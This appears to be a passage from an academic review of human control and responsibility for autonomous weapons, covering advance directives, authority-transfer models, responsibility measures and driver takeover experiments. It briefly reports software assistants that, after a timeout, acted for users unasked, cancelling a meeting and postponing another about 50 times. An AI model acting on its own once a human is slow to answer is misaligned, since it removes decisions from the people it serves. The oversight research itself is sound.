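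Devitt (2023) gives three conditions for moral responsibility in *Meaningful Human Command*, a chapter with the same title as the later one by Hepworth and colleagues. The person must decide freely, know the circumstances and be able to act on the decision. For the second condition, Devitt borrows from medicine, where a patient's consent can be invalid if the doctor obtained it with misleading or insufficient information. Likewise, a commander who received partial information from someone with an agenda did not decide freely enough to be responsible. Taking advice is fine, provided that the person weighs it with reasons of their own.

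Devitt is less clear about people who trust a machine too much, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In one place, Devitt says commanders who give in to it have abdicated their duty, which sounds like blame. In another, Devitt says people are not responsible if their reduced role in a system has made them lose their grasp of the situation. Both judgements can be right, because an officer who stopped reading the machine's explanations because it had been correct all week has abdicated, but an officer whose screen never showed any explanations has not.

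Amoroso and Tamburrini would require weapons to give operators understandable information about how the machine processes its data, and the reasons for each target it proposes. They also want training in the weapon's known and likely limits. For the anti-tank weapon, this suggests that the officer would need to know:

- what the machine has classified the vehicle as, and which sensors support that;
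- what else could produce the same readings, and whether anything has ruled it out, which the operator of the patrol vessel never learned;
- whether the weapon is working in conditions where it is known to do badly;
- what has changed since the selection;
- what will probably happen if the officer refuses or waits.

A confidence score can't replace this. In Devitt's example, the software on a ground vehicle reports 95 per cent confidence that the object ahead is an enemy truck. The figure measures how well the object fits the software's model, not the chance that a truck is there. An enemy could produce the same score with cardboard cut-outs of wheels, and in fog the software might classify every vehicle as a truck.

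Few people could absorb all this in a minute, let alone for one target after another. An approver who had studied the weapon beforehand and knew the area would have much less to learn. Several authors go further and propose that people make the important decisions before the mission starts.

### Deciding in advance

Devitt proposes an advance control directive, modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would refuse if they later became unable to decide. A commander would similarly authorise in advance what a machine may do while nobody can intervene. People might be unable to intervene because events move too fast, because they move too slowly for anyone to keep paying attention, or because there are too many machines to follow.

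To prepare the directive, the commander works through possible missions in simulation with lawyers, engineers and experts in decision-making. They slow down the fast encounters and speed up the slow ones until a person can follow what the machine does. The commander then signs a document that covers:

- the machine's capabilities and weaknesses, and the terrain and weather it needs;
- the types of mission it may carry out, and the legal limits on them;
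- the commander's goals and attitude to risk;
- which functions the manufacturer answers for and which behaviour the commander has authorised;
- what the machine must record, so that the commander can review it once contact returns.

Devitt wants a named commander to be responsible even though a team does the work. Senior commanders would need only a summary of the main decision points, but would still accept ultimate responsibility for the deployment. Devitt claims only that a directive should set out why using a given weapon is justified, if it is, and the directive doesn't itself show that the use is right.

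The directive for the anti-tank weapon would record that the weapon can't distinguish bulldozers from tanks, and someone who understood this would sign it. That would help a lot with tracing but less with tracking, as the medical experience suggests. Devitt reports plenty of evidence that care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and few conversations go deep enough to cover what happens. Devitt answers that people can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that it won't change its mind. This is true, but the enemy and the civilians can still do something that nobody simulated.

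The comparison with medicine is also limited because a care directive has authority only as a patient's decision about their own body. A commander's directive mostly affects other people, such as the driver of the bulldozer, who did not agree to it. The comparison is therefore more helpful for judging how well informed the commander must be than whether the commander may decide at all.

Hepworth and colleagues use "meaningful human command" for a looser arrangement, in which the commander sets a purpose and limits but doesn't approve a list of actions in advance. Designers and soldiers shape the machine's constraints and preferences, and train with it until commanders know its limits, rather than trying to predict everything it will do. A machine could even split its mission into parts and assign them to other machines. Hepworth and colleagues want accountability to depend more on the whole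 unit's norms and controls, and less on one person's ability to understand and override the machine.

This is closer to how armies already work, but a machine can't take responsibility for its choices as a lieutenant does when departing from the plan to serve the commander's purpose. When a machine departs from the plan in this way, responsibility has to return to people who, by design, did not try to predict its choice. If only the unit as a whole is accountable, it isn't clear who in it has to explain the bulldozer. The Australian doctrine that Hepworth and colleagues rely on at least settles that question by giving command to an individual.

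Wood goes furthest, arguing that people can keep meaningful control of a weapon that nobody can supervise or recall once it is on its way. Wood uses Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules for an attack, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. On Wood's view, control depends on the policy loop. The people deploying the anti-tank weapon can choose the area and the hour, such as a night when no farmer will be out. They can limit its range and ammunition, set it to switch off after an hour, upload markings that identify what it must never attack, and require consistent readings from several sensors before it fires.

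Wood compares a commander whose weapon still hits a bulldozer to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which the enemy is shooting. The soldier knows that civilians might be inside, and controls the grenade even though the outcome depends partly on luck. Wood calls such weapons "will-extending".

This reverses the usual ranking, in which a weapon counts as better controlled the more steps a person has to take. On Wood's view, a commander who plans carefully and then leaves the weapon to operate on its own may have more control than an officer who approves every shot by reflex. That seems right about those two people, but Wood assumes that commanders are competent and act in good faith, and compares them with approvers who have stopped thinking. A commander who accepts the manufacturer's default settings without reading them has also deferred to a machine. The grenade also lands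 within seconds, whereas an autonomous weapon may attack much later. Wood accepts that precautions must grow with distance and time, but doesn't say at what point they stop being enough.

### Control that varies with the weapon and its use

Amoroso and Tamburrini think that planning alone is rarely enough for meaningful control, and they criticise the Dutch government for holding that commanders can exercise it at the planning stage. Planning may be enough for fixed targets that people have already located. But when targets turn up during the mission, a state that relies on planning alone still has a duty to protect civilians and no means of influencing what happens to them. Amoroso and Tamburrini also reject a ban on all autonomy in weapons, which would rule out the guns and missiles that protect ships and towns from incoming fire.

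They want people to fill three roles whatever the weapon. A person must be able to prevent a malfunction from killing civilians, someone must be in a position to bear criminal liability for a crime, and a moral agent must make the decisions about who lives or dies. How much control this takes depends on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. Weapons that loiter, learn or operate in swarms need more control because people find them harder to predict. Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a scale of five levels from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

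| Level | Who does what | When they would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them | By default |
| 3 | Software selects the target and a person must approve it | If states agree, for targets that people chose during planning, or for attacks on people where there are no civilians |
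| 4 | Software selects and attacks, and a person can veto | If states agree, for defence against objects such as incoming missiles |
| 5 | Nobody takes part after activation | Not at all, unless the area and time are so narrow that the choice of target is reliably a person's |

The officer who approved the shot at the bulldozer was working at level 3. Amoroso and Tamburrini would not allow that level for a weapon that picks its own targets in an area where civilians work. They would allow it for a target that people chose during planning, because the approver then only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. This fits the earlier point about inherited decisions, since an officer may be able to check for changes in a minute but not to identify the target again from the start.

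Amoroso and Tamburrini disagree with Wood mainly over who should decide whether a weapon is predictable enough for a given use. Wood leaves this to the commanders who deploy it, within the law. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require states to agree on each exception beforehand and apply the stricter levels of human control everywhere else. Their approach is slower and would sometimes forbid a use that a careful commander could justify, but commanders in the middle of a battle have strong reasons to be optimistic about a weapon they need.

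The levels themselves are less convincing. They describe who takes each step, while most of the arguments about approval concern what that person knows. An operator shown three suggested vehicles and a countdown has to exercise no more judgement than one shown a single vehicle and a countdown, yet the first arrangement is level 2 and generally allowed, while the second is level 3 and needs an international agreement. The requirements for explanation and training would help, but they apply to both levels. Amoroso and Tamburrini's example of the high seas as a place without civilians can also mislead, because merchant and fishing crews work there every day.

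## Mathematical models of authority transfer and of the operator's share in a decision

Engineers have built models for two questions that Amoroso and Tamburrini's levels leave open. Some calculate when control should pass between a person and a machine, including how long the machine should wait for the person's answer. Others estimate how much of the outcome the person determined. Nearly all the evidence behind these models comes from offices, laboratories and simulations, so their numbers illustrate the method and don't describe any weapon in service.

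### How long to wait for a person

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe's *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011, first published in a journal in 2002) started from failures in their own office, where they had built software assistants that rescheduled meetings and put researchers forward to give talks. At first, an assistant that had learned to leave a decision to its user would wait indefinitely for an answer while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The team added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided by itself. One assistant then cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because its user hadn't replied in time. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

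Their remedy was to plan a whole sequence of transfers in advance, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy. In their notation, H stands for the human, A for the software agent, and D for an action that buys time, such as postponing the meeting. H(5)A means that the human has five minutes to decide, and the agent decides if no answer comes. To compare strategies, Scerri and colleagues calculate what each is worth on average from four quantities:

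- the quality of the decision each party would probably make, allowing for the cost of mistakes;
- the chance that the party in control will answer at any given moment;
- the cost of waiting, which grows until some deadline;
- the price of buying time, and how much time it buys.

A decision is worth its quality minus the cost of waiting for it. If the agent waits until time T and then decides, the strategy is worth

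∫₀ᵀ P(t) × (Q(t) − W(t)) dt + S(T) × (q(T) − W(T))

Here P(t) is the probability density of an answer at time t, Q is the quality of the person's decision, q is the quality of the agent's, and W is the penalty for waiting. S(T) is the chance that no answer has come by time T. The first term covers answers that arrive by time T, and the second covers the case where none does.

Suppose the person's decision is worth 10 points and the machine's is worth 4. The person takes five minutes to answer on average, with the same chance of answering in every minute, and waiting t minutes subtracts 0.1t² points. Another minute of waiting has roughly a one in five chance of gaining 6 points, which is worth 1.2. The loss from waiting grows at a rate of 0.2t points per minute. That rate reaches 1.2 after six minutes, so the machine should decide then. This strategy is worth about 6.5 points, compared with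 4 if the machine decides at once and 5 if it waits for as long as the person takes.

Applied to the force function, the same strategy would let a vessel fire because its operator had not answered. As a safeguard, Scerri and colleagues gave their office assistants constraints that let users forbid particular actions. A navy could likewise forbid every strategy that ends with the machine releasing a weapon. The vessel could still request a decision, keep its distance to give the operator more time, and repeat the request.

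The assistants with planned strategies ran around the clock for months and made many thousands of decisions about who should decide, and their developers judged these decisions sensible. In separate tests, the agent acted more on its own when the penalty for delay was very low or very high than when it was moderate. Designers therefore can't assume that reducing this penalty will always leave more decisions to people.

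Scerri and colleagues also point out that an agent may not know whether the person realises they have control, for example if the request is in an unread email. An investigator with only the log would find that a human was in charge, even though that human did not know it.

### When to override and when to agree

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) lets either party start a transfer but gives the human more authority. While the person has control, it passes to the machine only if both agree. While the machine has control, the person can try to take it without the machine's agreement, but this succeeds only with probability p. This probability, called the override propensity, is how likely the person is to go through with a takeover that the machine has not requested. It may be low if the person is tired or trusts the machine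 too much. If both act to give the person control, the transfer always succeeds.

The model adds up three kinds of penalty over the whole task. The first is for poor performance by whoever has control, such as being at the wrong height. The second, h, applies each time the person acts to change who has control, and represents mental effort and divided attention. The third, a, applies each time the machine does so. Both parties try to minimise the same total.

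Suppose the machine has control. Let M be the expected future cost if the machine keeps it and N the expected future cost if the person has it. The useful options then cost:

- no transfer: M
- override by the person: h + pN + (1 − p)M
- agreed transfer: h + a + N

The best choice depends on the gap M − N, which is how much worse the machine would do. Overriding gives a lower total loss than leaving the machine in control once the gap exceeds h/p. An agreed transfer gives a lower total loss than overriding once the gap exceeds a/(1 − p), and a lower one than leaving the machine in control once it exceeds h + a. Overriding can give the lowest total loss of the three only if p is at least h/(h + a).

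In their simulation, Banik and Hovakimyan set h at 0.3 and a at 0.2, so p has to be at least 0.6. In a one-dimensional example where a drone is one metre from its correct height, human control would have a cost of 2.0 from then on. An agreed transfer always has a cost of 2.5.

| Cost if the machine keeps control | Cost of overriding, p = 0.7 | Cheapest option, p = 0.7 | Cost of overriding, p = 0.4 | Cheapest option, p = 0.4 |
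|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 2.42 | No transfer | 2.54 | No transfer |
| 2.6 | 2.48 | Override | 2.66 | Agreed transfer |
| 2.8 | 2.54 | Agreed transfer | 2.78 | Agreed transfer |

With an attentive person (p = 0.7), the machine should keep control until the gap reaches 0.43. Between 0.43 and 0.67 the person should override, and above 0.67 both should agree to a transfer. With a less attentive person (p = 0.4), overriding is never the best option, and the machine should keep control until the gap reaches 0.5. The rule printed in the paper would transfer control from about 0.33 in this second case, but according to the paper's table of costs, it is better to wait until 0.5.

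An inattentive operator therefore depends on the machine to request the transfer, and the model assumes that the machine can measure how badly it is performing. The patrol vessel had no such measure, so nothing triggered it to hand the identification back.

Transfers in the other direction also carry the penalty h + a, so a person should give up control only if the machine would do better by more than 0.5. Over a wide range, whoever already has control should keep it, even if the other would do slightly better. Someone else set these penalties earlier. If they double h to spare the operators' attention, the gap at which an attentive person should take over rises from 0.43 to 0.8. Whoever doubled h should have to answer for the extra time the machine spends in control.

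Banik and Hovakimyan tested the model on a simulated drone that had to descend to a set height. Over 1,000 runs, their method had an average cost of 40.5, which was 6 per cent lower than when the human always had control (43.2) and 11 per cent lower than when the machine always did (45.6). The paper's conclusion gives much larger reductions, which don't match its results. A simpler rule, which called in the human whenever the drone was too far from its target, had the highest average cost, 55.3. It did not factor in the cost of switching or whether the person was likely to act.

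No people took part. The "human" was a second control program, and the researchers chose its override propensity for each phase of the descent. Each run lasted three seconds, barely long enough for a real operator to look at the screen. The model assumes that a person is fully as capable in the first moment of control as later, and it leaves out takeover time, the interval between a machine's request and the person's first deliberate control input. An "optimal" switch may therefore give control to someone who isn't ready for it. The office model could represent this because it lets the quality of a person's decision change over time, but someone would first have to measure how it changes.

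In practice, Banik and Hovakimyan suggest estimating p by dividing the number of times a person overrode the machine by the number of times the machine had control and was not signalling to hand it over. If the result is too low, designers should alert the operator or stop relying on an override. This is good advice for any commander who has named an operator as the safeguard. But an operator who watched closely and saw no reason to step in would get the same low estimate as one who was asleep. Drills with deliberate machine errors would distinguish the two.

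### Negotiating the level of autonomy

Fixed costs are hard to set for unforeseen situations. Bakirtzis, Chiou and Theodorou (2024), in *Negotiating Control*, propose that the human and the robot negotiate the robot's level of autonomy, from full remote control to full autonomy. In their proposed design, a fast controller learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward, and a slower program checks its behaviour against written rules about what is required or forbidden. A negotiation module resolves conflicts between the two and sets the level of autonomy, and the operator takes part through an interface.

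*A Mini-Review on Mobile Manipulators with Variable Autonomy* (Contreras, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2024) classifies systems by who can change the level of autonomy. Only people can change it in a human-initiative system, only the machine can in an AI-initiative system, and either can in a mixed-initiative system. Accountability is probably simplest in a human-initiative system, because a person makes every change. In the other two, people can receive control that they neither requested nor expected.

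The proposal is short and reports no experiment. It also doesn't specify who prevails if the operator and the rule-checker still disagree when time runs out, and a weapon would need such a rule. Negotiating takes several messages, and Contreras and colleagues found that researchers working on robots with arms often ignored communication delays or didn't measure them.

Bakirtzis and colleagues also want the robot to learn from the periods when a person has control. One operator's takeover could then change what the robot later does under another operator, without the first operator knowing. To trace such a change, investigators would need a record of which takeovers had trained which version of the software.

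### How much the operator determined

A log can record that a person made the final decision without showing whether that decision changed the outcome. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, distinguish role responsibility, the duties a person answers for, from causal responsibility, what the person contributed to the outcome. They measure causal responsibility by how well someone could predict the outcome from the machine's part alone.

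The measure uses entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. If an outcome X can turn out in several ways, each with probability p, its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p log₂ p

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. Let Z be what the weapon does, and Y everything the machine sensed, concluded and recommended. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty about Z that remains for someone who already knows Y. The operator's share is

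H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

The operator's share is 0 if the machine's part always predicts the outcome, because no uncertainty remains, and 1 if the machine's part doesn't help predict it.

In Douer and Meyer's example of a weapon, the machine classifies each object as a target or not, and a person who also has other information makes the final decision. The person can refuse an attack that the machine recommends or attack an object that it rejected. The outcome is therefore the person's choice, X, and the person's share becomes H(X|Y) / H(X).

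Suppose the machine advises firing half the time, and the operator departs from its advice in 5 per cent of cases of each kind.

1. The operator fires in 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5 of all cases, so H(X) is 1 bit.
2. Once the advice is known, the operator's choice is a 95 to 5 bet, with an entropy of −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05, or about 0.29 bits.
3. The share is 0.29 / 1 = 0.29.

If the operator departs from the advice in 1 per cent of cases, the share falls to about 0.08. The share is not simply the percentage of decisions the operator changed, and some other patterns of behaviour give odd results.

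| How often the machine advises firing | What the operator does | Operator's share |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time | Departs from 5% of advice of each kind | 0.29 |
| Half the time | Refuses 5% of advice to fire, never fires against advice | 0.14 |
| One time in ten | Departs from 5% of advice of each kind | 0.49 |
| Half the time | Tosses a coin and ignores the advice | 1 |
| Half the time | Always does the opposite | 0 |

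The second row most closely matches the patrol vessel, whose operator can refuse a shot but can't initiate one. The last two rows show that the measure captures how unpredictable the operator is to someone who knows the machine's advice, not how good the operator's judgement is. Douer and Meyer exclude such cases from their calculations by assuming a rational operator who makes the best use of all the information.

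Under that assumption, the person's share depends largely on how well the person and the machine can each distinguish targets from other objects. In their example, the share fell below 20 per cent when the machine was more than twice as good at this as the person, and was close to zero when it was more than three times as good. The share rose if the person and the machine required different amounts of evidence to justify an attack. With a machine three times as good, a large difference raised the person's share from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent, because a rational person relies less on advice based on different priorities.

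Douer and Meyer also found that approving each attack and being able to veto it can give the operator the same share in the decision, because the same information reaches the same person either way. Amoroso and Tamburrini put these arrangements on different levels. Douer and Meyer's model leaves out time, which is where the two arrangements differ most. If the operator falls asleep, a weapon that needs approval holds fire, while one that only a veto can stop attacks anyway.

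A small share doesn't determine who is to blame. Two operators could each follow the machine's advice, whether to fire or to hold fire, 200 times in a row. One checks every case against a separate camera and finds that the machine is right, while the other never checks. Both have a share of 0, but if the machine is wrong the next time, only the first is likely to notice. The measure is more useful for judging a system before anyone uses it. If designers expect the operator's share to be 0.05, an army shouldn't present that operator as its main safeguard.

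### Measured and felt shares

People don't always use advice as well as they do in the model. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested this with 60 students in one experiment and 30 in another. The students played factory inspectors and decided from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green square showed the machine's classification. Each student made 100 decisions with each of two machines, and the researchers analysed the last 50 of each. They varied how hard the rectangles were to tell apart and how accurate the machine was. Afterwards, the students rated their own contribution from 1 to 7.

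| Experiment | Student's ability | Machine | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 1 | Low | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 1 | High | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 1 | High | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| 2 | Low | Accurate | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| 2 | Low | Accurate, but set to give many false alarms | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

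The predictions were mostly close, except when students with low ability had an accurate machine. These students overestimated their own eyesight and overruled the machine so often that they would have done better by copying it. A higher human share therefore came with worse decisions, so a regulator who simply demanded a larger share could make a weapon less accurate.

How much the students felt they had contributed closely matched their measured share, with a correlation of 0.94 based on only six group averages. But this feeling depended more on how good they thought the machine was than on what they had actually contributed. Operators who have heard that a weapon is excellent might therefore feel less involved in its decisions, even if they overrule it as often as anyone else.

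Feeling that one contributed little also differs from thinking that nobody should answer for the result. Douer and Meyer separately asked whether a human working with the machine "remains responsible for the classification process". In the first experiment, students with low ability and an accurate machine gave this an average of 4.3, but rated their own contribution at 2.5. Douer and Meyer rescaled both sets of answers and concluded that people judge others much as they judge themselves. The original scores suggest that the students could also have treated contribution and responsibility as separate questions.

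The participants were mostly engineering students sorting rectangles, with immediate feedback and nobody at risk. Comparable evidence from weapon operators would be hard to get. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), an early demonstration of the model, notes that many organisations have too few people in a given role for a systematic survey.

### Judging one decision

*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) adds two measures for single events, because an average over many decisions can't show what one operator contributed to one attack. The first estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the operator. The second compares the value of the chosen action with the value of the best available action, given what the operator knew.

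They give an example in which a fifth of all objects are real signals, which for a weapon would be targets. The machine reports a target, and its report alone would raise the probability that the object is one to 72 per cent. The person's observation alone would put the probability at 1 per cent. Together, the two sources give 8 per cent. The person refuses to act, and the object turns out to be a target.

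By the first measure, the person contributed 79 per cent of the information. For the second, Douer and Meyer assign 10 points to a correct decision, −10 to acting on a false target and −20 to missing a real one. Refusing was worth 7.6 points on average and acting −8.4, so the refusal was completely reasonable and the person did nothing wrong, despite having a large share in a bad outcome.

The score for reasonableness depends on the scale of the points as well as on the decision. In another of their examples, the second-best action scores 78 per cent because it was nearly as good as the best. If the analyst multiplied all the points by ten, the same action would score about 9 per cent, although the choice would be no worse. To use such a figure, a court would need an agreed scale and would have to accept somebody's estimate of how many points a civilian death is worth.

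A more serious problem for cases like the patrol vessel is that the measure is based on what people knew, not on what they should have found out. Because Operator A never opened the vessel's log, doing nothing about the red dot looks more reasonable. Investigators could address this by calculating the score twice, once with what the operator knew and once with what the operator could have learned in the time available. The second calculation would include the log entry for A, but investigators would first have to decide whether to include it for B, who had much less time.

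## Experiments on how well people take back control

Operator B had ninety seconds to learn enough to judge the vessel's request. Whether that was long enough depends partly on how quickly people can take over a task from a machine. Researchers have studied this extensively with cars that drive themselves for part of a journey. In a typical experiment, a volunteer in a driving simulator does a memory task while the simulated car drives itself. The car then signals the volunteer to take over, and the researchers measure how soon the volunteer acts and how well they drive afterwards.

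### Why watching is poor preparation for acting

A person steering a car learns from each turn of the wheel how the car responds, and has reason to check the mirrors because they may soon need to change lanes. A person who only monitors the automation gets none of this feedback and has less reason to check the mirrors. When asked to take back control, this person must find out what is happening and act on it almost at the same time. Psychologists call the resulting loss of performance the out-of-the-loop effect.

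Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, summarise earlier research on two causes of poor takeovers. Long periods of monitoring make people less vigilant and slower to react, and other tasks take their attention off the road. Drivers who have been reading look at the road less often than drivers who have been listening to something, and they take over more slowly and less steadily.

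Researchers usually explain the effect through situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley divided into perceiving what is there, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. A person can perceive something without understanding it or being able to project what will happen next. On the patrol vessel, B could see a red dot, but knew what it meant only from the vessel's label and had almost no basis for predicting what the boat would do.

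Making people watch the scene doesn't fully solve the problem. *Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Radlmayr and colleagues in which drivers who kept their eyes on the road for much longer were not necessarily more aware of the situation.

### How soon people act

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on takeovers. Takeover time ends with the first deliberate input, which researchers generally define as turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or moving the brake pedal by more than 10 per cent. The review doesn't count putting hands back on the wheel, which is closer to a reflex and takes about the same time across situations.

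The review cites a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang and colleagues. The studies' average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. People may be quicker on real roads. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported, though the drivers and situations may also have differed from those in the simulators.

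Most drivers respond within a few seconds, but some need much longer, so a designer who allows only the average response time will leave a considerable share of drivers unprepared.

The review also lists results from individual experiments that show some of what affects takeover time, including experiments by Körber and colleagues (2016), Li and colleagues (2018), Yoon and colleagues (2019) and Wu and colleagues (2024).

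| What the researchers varied | Shorter average | Longer average |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic (Körber, younger drivers) | Light: 2.58 s | Heavy: 3.52 s |
| Phone conversation (Körber, younger drivers in light traffic) | None: 2.58 s | Talking: 2.76 s |
| Age, among drivers who were reading (Li) | Younger: 3.61 s | Older: 4.33 s |
| Type of warning, among drivers watching a video (Yoon) | Visual, sound and vibration: 1.95 s | Visual only: 2.42 s |
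| Time budget (Wu) | 3 seconds: 2.07 s | 11 seconds: 3.47 s |

Not all of these effects are consistent. Körber and colleagues found no significant difference between older and younger drivers, for example.

The last row of the table matters most for anyone who sets a deadline. The time budget is the time between the request to take over and the moment the machine can no longer handle the situation. People tend to act faster when the budget is short, so a designer who tests only a 3-second budget will record quick takeovers and may conclude that 3 seconds is enough.

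Drivers who respond quickly can still respond badly. According to the review, those with very little time tend to overreact, for example by braking too hard. Overreacting can even improve a driver's result on some common safety measures. One of these is how close the car came, in seconds, to hitting the obstacle, and a driver can do well on it by braking so abruptly that the cars behind are in danger.

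### How much warning is enough

Recommended time budgets in the reviewed experiments range from 5 to 15 seconds, and researchers have often used 7. Liang and colleagues subtracted the takeover time from the recommended budget in experiments that reported both. Drivers needed 2.65 seconds on average to make their first input and another 6 seconds to deal with the situation.

More warning doesn't always help, because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm and ignore it. The review therefore proposes that takeovers improve as warning time increases, then level off and slowly get worse. This curve is based on the general pattern of earlier findings and has not yet been measured.

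Gomaa and colleagues tested time budgets of 4, 8 and 12 seconds for taking over from a self-driving car. They analysed results from 37 of the 42 people they recruited. Each person was doing a simple visual task when the car announced that it would soon stop driving itself, and a countdown showed the time left. There was no hazard ahead. The driver took over by pressing a button on the steering wheel and then drove for 40 to 60 seconds.

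| Budget | Average time left when the driver took over | Average time used |
|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 1.3 s | 2.7 s |
| 8 s | 4.6 s | 3.4 s |
| 12 s | 8.3 s | 3.7 s |

With 12 seconds to take back control, drivers used only one second more than with 4. They felt more rushed with 4 seconds, but the time available had no significant effect on where they looked, their speed or their steering. This doesn't show that 4 seconds would be enough in an emergency, because these drivers had no hazard to avoid and could press a button before they understood the traffic around them.

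The experiment also offers some evidence that people recover slowly. After a takeover, about 4 per cent of drivers' glances went to the mirrors, compared with more than 7 per cent when they drove by hand the whole time. But a separate analysis of the mirrors alone found no significant difference. Gomaa and colleagues recommend 12 seconds in busy surroundings because, they say, drivers looked at traffic signs more often there. In their results, however, drivers looked at signs more often in quiet surroundings.

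Some people don't respond at all when asked to take back control. In a second experiment by the same team, 29 drivers missed a total of 18 requests. Of these, 15 had appeared on a tablet beside the steering wheel and 3 in the driver's line of sight. The simulated car then stopped by itself, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so it would need some other fallback.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, studied the time left after the driver's first input. In a simulator at Delft University of Technology, 57 drivers each completed nine takeovers. The car drove at 100 km/h and gave 7 seconds' warning of a crash ahead. The driver had to stop a memory task, change lanes to pass the crash, return to the original lane and hand control back to the car when it seemed safe.

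Nobody crashed. Drivers braked and steered most smoothly, and were most satisfied, when 5 to 6 seconds remained after their first input. But everyone had the same 7 seconds, so only drivers who acted within 2 seconds had that much time left. They may have done better because they were more skilled or had less traffic to deal with. Testing whether the extra time itself helped would have required varying the 7-second limit.

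Most drivers wanted more than 7 seconds to take back control. The time they preferred, in seconds, was roughly 6.14 plus 0.86 times their takeover time. Drivers who took 3 seconds to act wanted about 8.7 seconds, and those who took 6 seconds wanted about 11.3. Mercedes-Benz gives drivers 10 seconds on real roads.

The researchers stopped recording at the lane change, so they report no results on how well drivers judged when to hand control back. A person who hands it back too early leaves the machine with an unfinished problem. With a weapon, the machine might then continue with a target that the operator had started to doubt but had not yet ruled out.

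Whoever sets a time budget makes an assumption about what people can do in that time. Liang and colleagues note in their review that if the budget is too short, a crash may result from the design and not just from the driver's behaviour. They want systems to present the budget as an uncertain estimate. The countdown on B's screen showed when the decision was due but gave no indication of whether ninety seconds was enough to make it well.

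### Being aware and being able to cope

A person can understand a situation and still handle it badly. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) separated situation awareness from spare capacity, its term for a person's ability to do a task minus what the task demands. A beginner may know exactly where the other cars are and still have little spare capacity for a tight lane change.

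The researchers analysed 466 takeovers by 57 drivers, apparently from the same Delft experiment, so their findings are not independent evidence. They measured awareness and spare capacity with questionnaires and eye tracking. They trained computer models to predict each driver's performance, starting with facts such as age and driving experience. The table shows how much the prediction error fell when they added awareness or spare capacity.

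| What the model predicted | Error reduction from adding awareness | Error reduction from adding spare capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Time to press the button for manual control | 9% | 3% |
| Time to look back at the road | 10% | 1% |
| Time to the first deliberate input | 6% | 12% |
| Largest steering angle | 3% | 10% |
| Hardest braking | 3% | 13% |

The reductions of 3 per cent or less were not statistically significant. Awareness mostly helped predict how quickly drivers looked up and pressed the button, while spare capacity better predicted how smoothly they then drove. If the same is true of weapon operators, those with little practice or too much to do will need more than better awareness of the target to take over smoothly.

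However, the drivers rated their own abilities and the difficulty of the task after each takeover. Someone who had just braked hard may have rated the task as difficult for that reason, so poor performance could have caused the low rating instead of the other way round.

The situation can matter more than what a person was doing before the request to take over. Azimi and colleagues had 38 drivers take over when a pedestrian walked into the road and stopped, or when a crashed car blocked a lane. Beforehand, the drivers had no other task, held a conversation or did a memory task. After their first input, they took about 15 seconds to deal with the pedestrian and about 6.5 seconds less to deal with the crashed car. Neither the conversation nor the memory task made a significant difference to these times.

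The longer time for the pedestrian doesn't mean that people drove worse, since it can be sensible to wait when a pedestrian may move again. The memory task didn't clearly make the takeovers harder either. Drivers rated trials with the memory task as less mentally demanding than trials with no other task, so the experiment may not have tested a heavy mental load.

The Delft results were broadly similar. Denser traffic led to harder braking and sharper steering, while a more difficult memory task did not significantly change either. Besides banning distractions at the console, commanders therefore need to know which situations the machine will pass to the operator, and have operators practise the difficult ones.

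### One operator and several vehicles

Each driver in these experiments had to think about only one car. An operator of several uncrewed vehicles may still be dealing with one vehicle's request when a second vehicle sends another. The operator then has to learn where the second vehicle is, which orders it is following, what it has found and what it has already ruled out. When the operator returns to the first vehicle, he or she has to continue from earlier decisions, even though the scene may have changed since then.

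A simple calculation shows how the number of vehicles affects this. Suppose each vehicle asks for help at random, once every ten minutes on average, and the operator needs t minutes per request. With N vehicles, the chance that at least one of the others asks while the operator is busy is

1 − e^(−(N − 1)t/10)

| Vehicles | Chance of an overlap if a request takes 60 seconds | Chance of an overlap if it takes 80 seconds |
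|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 12% |
| 4 | 26% | 33% |
| 8 | 50% | 61% |

The last column adds 20 seconds per request for the operator to work out what is happening around the vehicle. Eight vehicles send 48 requests an hour, which would take 48 minutes at 60 seconds each but 64 minutes at 80 seconds each, more than the hour available. The operator must then let some requests lapse or spend less time on each, and the easiest way to save time is to accept whatever the vehicle recommends.

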